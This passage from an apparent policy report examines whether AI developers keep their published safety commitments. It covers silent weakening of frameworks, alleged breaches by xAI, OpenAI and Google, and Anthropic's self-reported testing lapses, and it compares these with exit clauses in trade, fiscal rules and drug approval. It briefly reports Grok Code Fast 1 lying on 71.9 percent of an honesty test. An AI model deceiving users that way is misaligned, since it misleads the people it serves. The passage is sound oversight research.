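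A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, and did not mention 30 percent even in general terms. They did not clearly identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, and no second person coded the texts independently. Zhu also counted any change that both weakened and strengthened a commitment as a weakening, which raises the 75 percent figure somewhat.

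Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with software, so frequent revision is not necessarily a bad sign. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise and whether they resolve the open questions they have listed. His approach would lead to many changes, but it doesn't explain why three-quarters of them would loosen the terms. Perhaps the first versions promised too much. Whatever the reason, a compliance rate based only on the current text leaves out every promise a developer has already dropped.

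### Three alleged breaches

There is much less evidence about developers' conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases that The Midas Project regards as failures to follow the rules.

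In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 percent of the time.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability.

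The third case, also from February 2026, concerns Google's Deep Think mode. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had run further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the updated Deep Think was already running on a new model.

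In Gallagher's account, each of the three companies argued that its obligation did not cover the case, rather than using a written escape clause. No outside body could rule on the argument before the model shipped. The xAI case is the easiest to judge because anyone can compare 71.9 with 50. These cases do not give a rate of breach, since a watchdog looks for failures and few people notice when a developer follows its rules, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

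California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by using a "flawed and exploitable" environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is suing under general laws on business conduct and public nuisance, so it could win without showing that OpenAI had broken its framework.

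### Whether companies promised governments early access

Sometimes the parties cannot agree on what was promised. At the end of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's prime minister announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to cooperate on safety tests of new models before their release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The following spring, a Center for AI Safety newsletter relayed a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's testing institute its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. In 2025 Google told *Time* that it had shared a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the institute only after launch.

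The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official text, contains no promise by any company to hand over a model, although many people concluded that the companies had broken their word. In it, the governments and ten named companies and company units "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. It states that tests should take place before and after deployment and gives governments an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen, but it doesn't specify a date or a model.

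The companies may have promised more in private, and Sunak had a reason to make the outcome sound firm. Judging by the published text, the companies fell short of an aim they had endorsed but broke no definite commitment. They also benefited from the stronger reading for as long as they left it uncorrected. The dispute would have been much shorter if the text had committed each company to giving the institute its next model, for example, 30 days before release.

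### What Anthropic reported about itself

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four lapses. One was the three-day delay in its latest tests, and the other three concerned how it tested.

- It replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
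- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

The late tests made little practical difference. The weak testing methods and the missing safety margin are more serious, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can fail to show that the model has already crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and no outsider checked that judgement at the time. In its new policy, the company lengthened the testing interval and noted that it could not yet measure the margin with confidence. It also began tracking the gaps in its testing methods. It concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance and a more flexible policy.

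No law required this disclosure. A developer that looks for its own lapses and publishes them will appear less compliant than one that never looks, so self-reported lapses should carry lighter penalties.

### Trade

International trade agreements have a much longer record. World Trade Organization (WTO) members promise to keep their tariffs below agreed ceilings, but they may add an antidumping duty when foreign firms sell goods at unfairly low prices and hurt a domestic industry. A country needs its own antidumping law to use this exit.

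Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt compared countries with and without such laws in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008). Countries able to use the exit were significantly more likely to join the WTO, agreed to tighter tariff ceilings, and charged lower tariffs in practice. This supports the theory that an exit can make a stricter promise acceptable.

Selection is a serious problem because a government that plans to open its markets may pass an antidumping law in preparation. Kucik and Reinhardt also found the reverse effect, that joining the WTO makes a country more likely to adopt such a law. They modelled the adoption of the law together with its results to separate its effects from selection, but this correction is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Low tariffs are also a looser measure than compliance. A country that promises a ceiling of 40 percent and charges 10 percent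 is cooperating, but possibly for reasons other than its promise.

Countries seem to use an exit more often when they don't have to compensate others for using it. An antidumping duty requires an investigation and normally expires after five years unless a review renews it, but the country owes no compensation. A second exit, called a safeguard, lets a country restrict fairly priced imports if a surge seriously injures an industry, but the country is then expected to compensate its trading partners or eventually face retaliation. From 1995 to 2020, WTO members opened more than 6,000 antidumping investigations and only about 400 safeguard investigations. Compensation is probably not the whole reason, since antidumping duties can also target a single country's firms.

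The United States used a safeguard in March 2002 to put tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel, planning to keep them for three years. The WTO's appeals body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the European Union was ready to impose duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods. President Bush lifted the tariffs that December. The ruling mattered because the European Union could retaliate with those duties. The appeals body also depended on the cooperation of WTO members, and it has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments to it.

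AI commitments have no equally good form of retaliation. If Tern's developer weakens its filter, a competitor could weaken its own in response, but this would hurt the public instead of the developer. A government could withhold contracts or access to computing power, which is closer to what the European Union threatened.

### Public budgets

Governments that limit their own deficits usually allow themselves an exit for emergencies. Whether they return to the limit afterwards depends largely on who can make them. European Union members promise to keep deficits below 3 percent of national income. Martin Larch and Stefano Santacroce compared budget figures from 1998 to 2019 with the EU's main fiscal rules and found that governments complied in just over half of cases. Ministers from the other member countries decide on penalties, and they have never fined a country for its deficit, even when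 Spain and Portugal missed their targets in 2016 and could have been fined up to 0.2 percent of national income.

The EU activated its general escape clause in March 2020 without an end date and left it in force until the end of 2023. In July 2024, ministers opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. An activation now expires after one year unless ministers extend it.

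The exit clause in India's fiscal law lets the government exceed its deficit target by half a percent of national income. The government used it in February 2020, just before the pandemic pushed the deficit above 9 percent. Its 2025–26 budget still planned a deficit of 4.4 percent, though the law had set a target of 3 percent for 2021. In Colombia, an independent committee gives an opinion when the government wants to suspend its fiscal rule. The committee objected in June 2025, but its opinion was not binding, and the government suspended the rule for three years.

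Germany's exit was harder to abuse. Its constitution lets parliament exceed the borrowing limit in an emergency, but only with a majority of all members and a repayment plan. The government borrowed under this clause during the pandemic and then moved €60 billion of unused borrowing rights into a climate fund. Opposition members sued, and in November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck the transfer down. Parliament loosened the borrowing limit itself in March 2025, but this took a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so the government could not do it alone.

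A government invokes these clauses in a crisis, so a large deficit afterwards may result from the crisis rather than the exit. Selection also affects studies of the rules themselves, because thrifty countries are more likely to adopt them. Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues pooled 30 studies in 2018 and found that fiscal rules appeared to reduce deficits, but the effect was weaker in studies that tried to correct for this selection.

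The German case is the most useful for AI because the people who objected had a reason and the right to sue. Under California's Senate Bill 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because statisticians can calculate a deficit to within a fraction of a percent, while METR and Anthropic had trouble establishing whether AI had doubled the speed of research.

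### Accelerated drug approval

The closest parallel to staged deployment is the FDA's accelerated approval, which began in 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that the drug benefits patients.

The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that the FDA had granted 278 of these accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Confirming trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. These figures don't show what share of trials finished on time, because some incomplete trials were not yet due and some completed ones had finished late. Huseyin Naci and colleagues found that companies had completed 19 of the 38 trials required for drugs approved this way from 2009 to 2013, after at least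 three years of follow-up.

Withdrawing a drug after a failed trial could also take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirming trial published in 2019 found no benefit, and the FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020. The company contested the proposal, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023. Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2017. Confirming trials showed that patients lived longer or better for 43 percent of these uses, but the FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval.

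Delay did companies little harm because they could sell the drug in the meantime and withdrawal was slow. Once a doctor can prescribe the drug, patients may also have little reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval. The agency must now set conditions for the trial, which can include target dates, by the time it approves the drug. Companies must report progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is a violation. The FDA also has a faster procedure for withdrawal, but approval still doesn't lapse automatically when a trial is late. The first drugs approved under these rules have been on sale for less than four years, so it is too early to know how much the rules have improved trial completion.

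Suppose an overseer lets the developer release Tern with its 80 percent filter in return for a promise to reach 99 percent within 90 days. Once Tern is earning money, the developer has less reason to keep that promise, like a drug company already selling a drug whose trial is unfinished. The overseer should require the better filter to be in testing before release, and permission to sell Tern should end on day 90 unless the filter passes.

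Selection also limits this comparison, because companies choose which drugs to submit and the FDA accepts only some of them. A larger difference from AI is that drug regulators know what a confirming trial should measure. Karnofsky points out that drug approval generally relies on health effects defined in advance, whereas AI risks are broader and vaguer, and some concern systems that do not exist yet. The FDA could also have refused approval in the first place, and no US agency has that power over AI models in general.

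### What made leaving costly

| Exit | Who can rule on it | What the party that leaves owes | Time limit | What happens if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO safeguard | WTO panel; appeals stalled since 2019 | Compensation, or it may face retaliation | Four years, extendable to eight | Trading partners raise tariffs |
| EU escape clause | Ministers of the member governments | Nothing | None in 2020; now one year, renewable | Fines, so far never imposed for a deficit |
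| German borrowing limit | Constitutional Court | A repayment plan | Parliament must justify each year's emergency | The court voids the borrowing |
| Accelerated approval since 2022 | The FDA | A confirming trial | Dates set for the trial | Faster withdrawal |
| Developer's framework under SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Nothing, if it revises the text first and justifies the change | None | Up to $1 million per violation of the current text |

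The exit provisions with the better record, in steel and in Germany, combined an outside ruling with a consequence that the losing side could not easily ignore. Deadlines alone were less effective, as the late drug trials show. These are only a handful of cases, and strong institutions may have produced both the strict terms and the compliance.

The same problem would affect any comparison between developers. Suppose that, whatever the terms, careful developers keep 90 percent of their promises and careless ones keep 40 percent. If only the careful ones accept strict terms, those terms will appear to raise compliance by 50 percentage points even though they have no effect. An overseer could learn more by imposing the same terms on every developer and comparing their conduct before and after, although other changes over that period could also affect their conduct.

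With so few developers, even a large difference could be luck. Suppose five of six developers with strict terms kept their promises and only two of six with loose terms did. If the terms made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 24 percent of the time. The drug studies could draw on dozens or hundreds of approvals, whereas only twelve of the Seoul signatories have published a framework.

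An average is also a poor guide when one failure could do irreversible harm. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, whereas a country can repeal a tariff or repay a debt. A developer with a 95 percent chance of keeping each of 20 independent commitments has only about a 36 percent chance of keeping them all.
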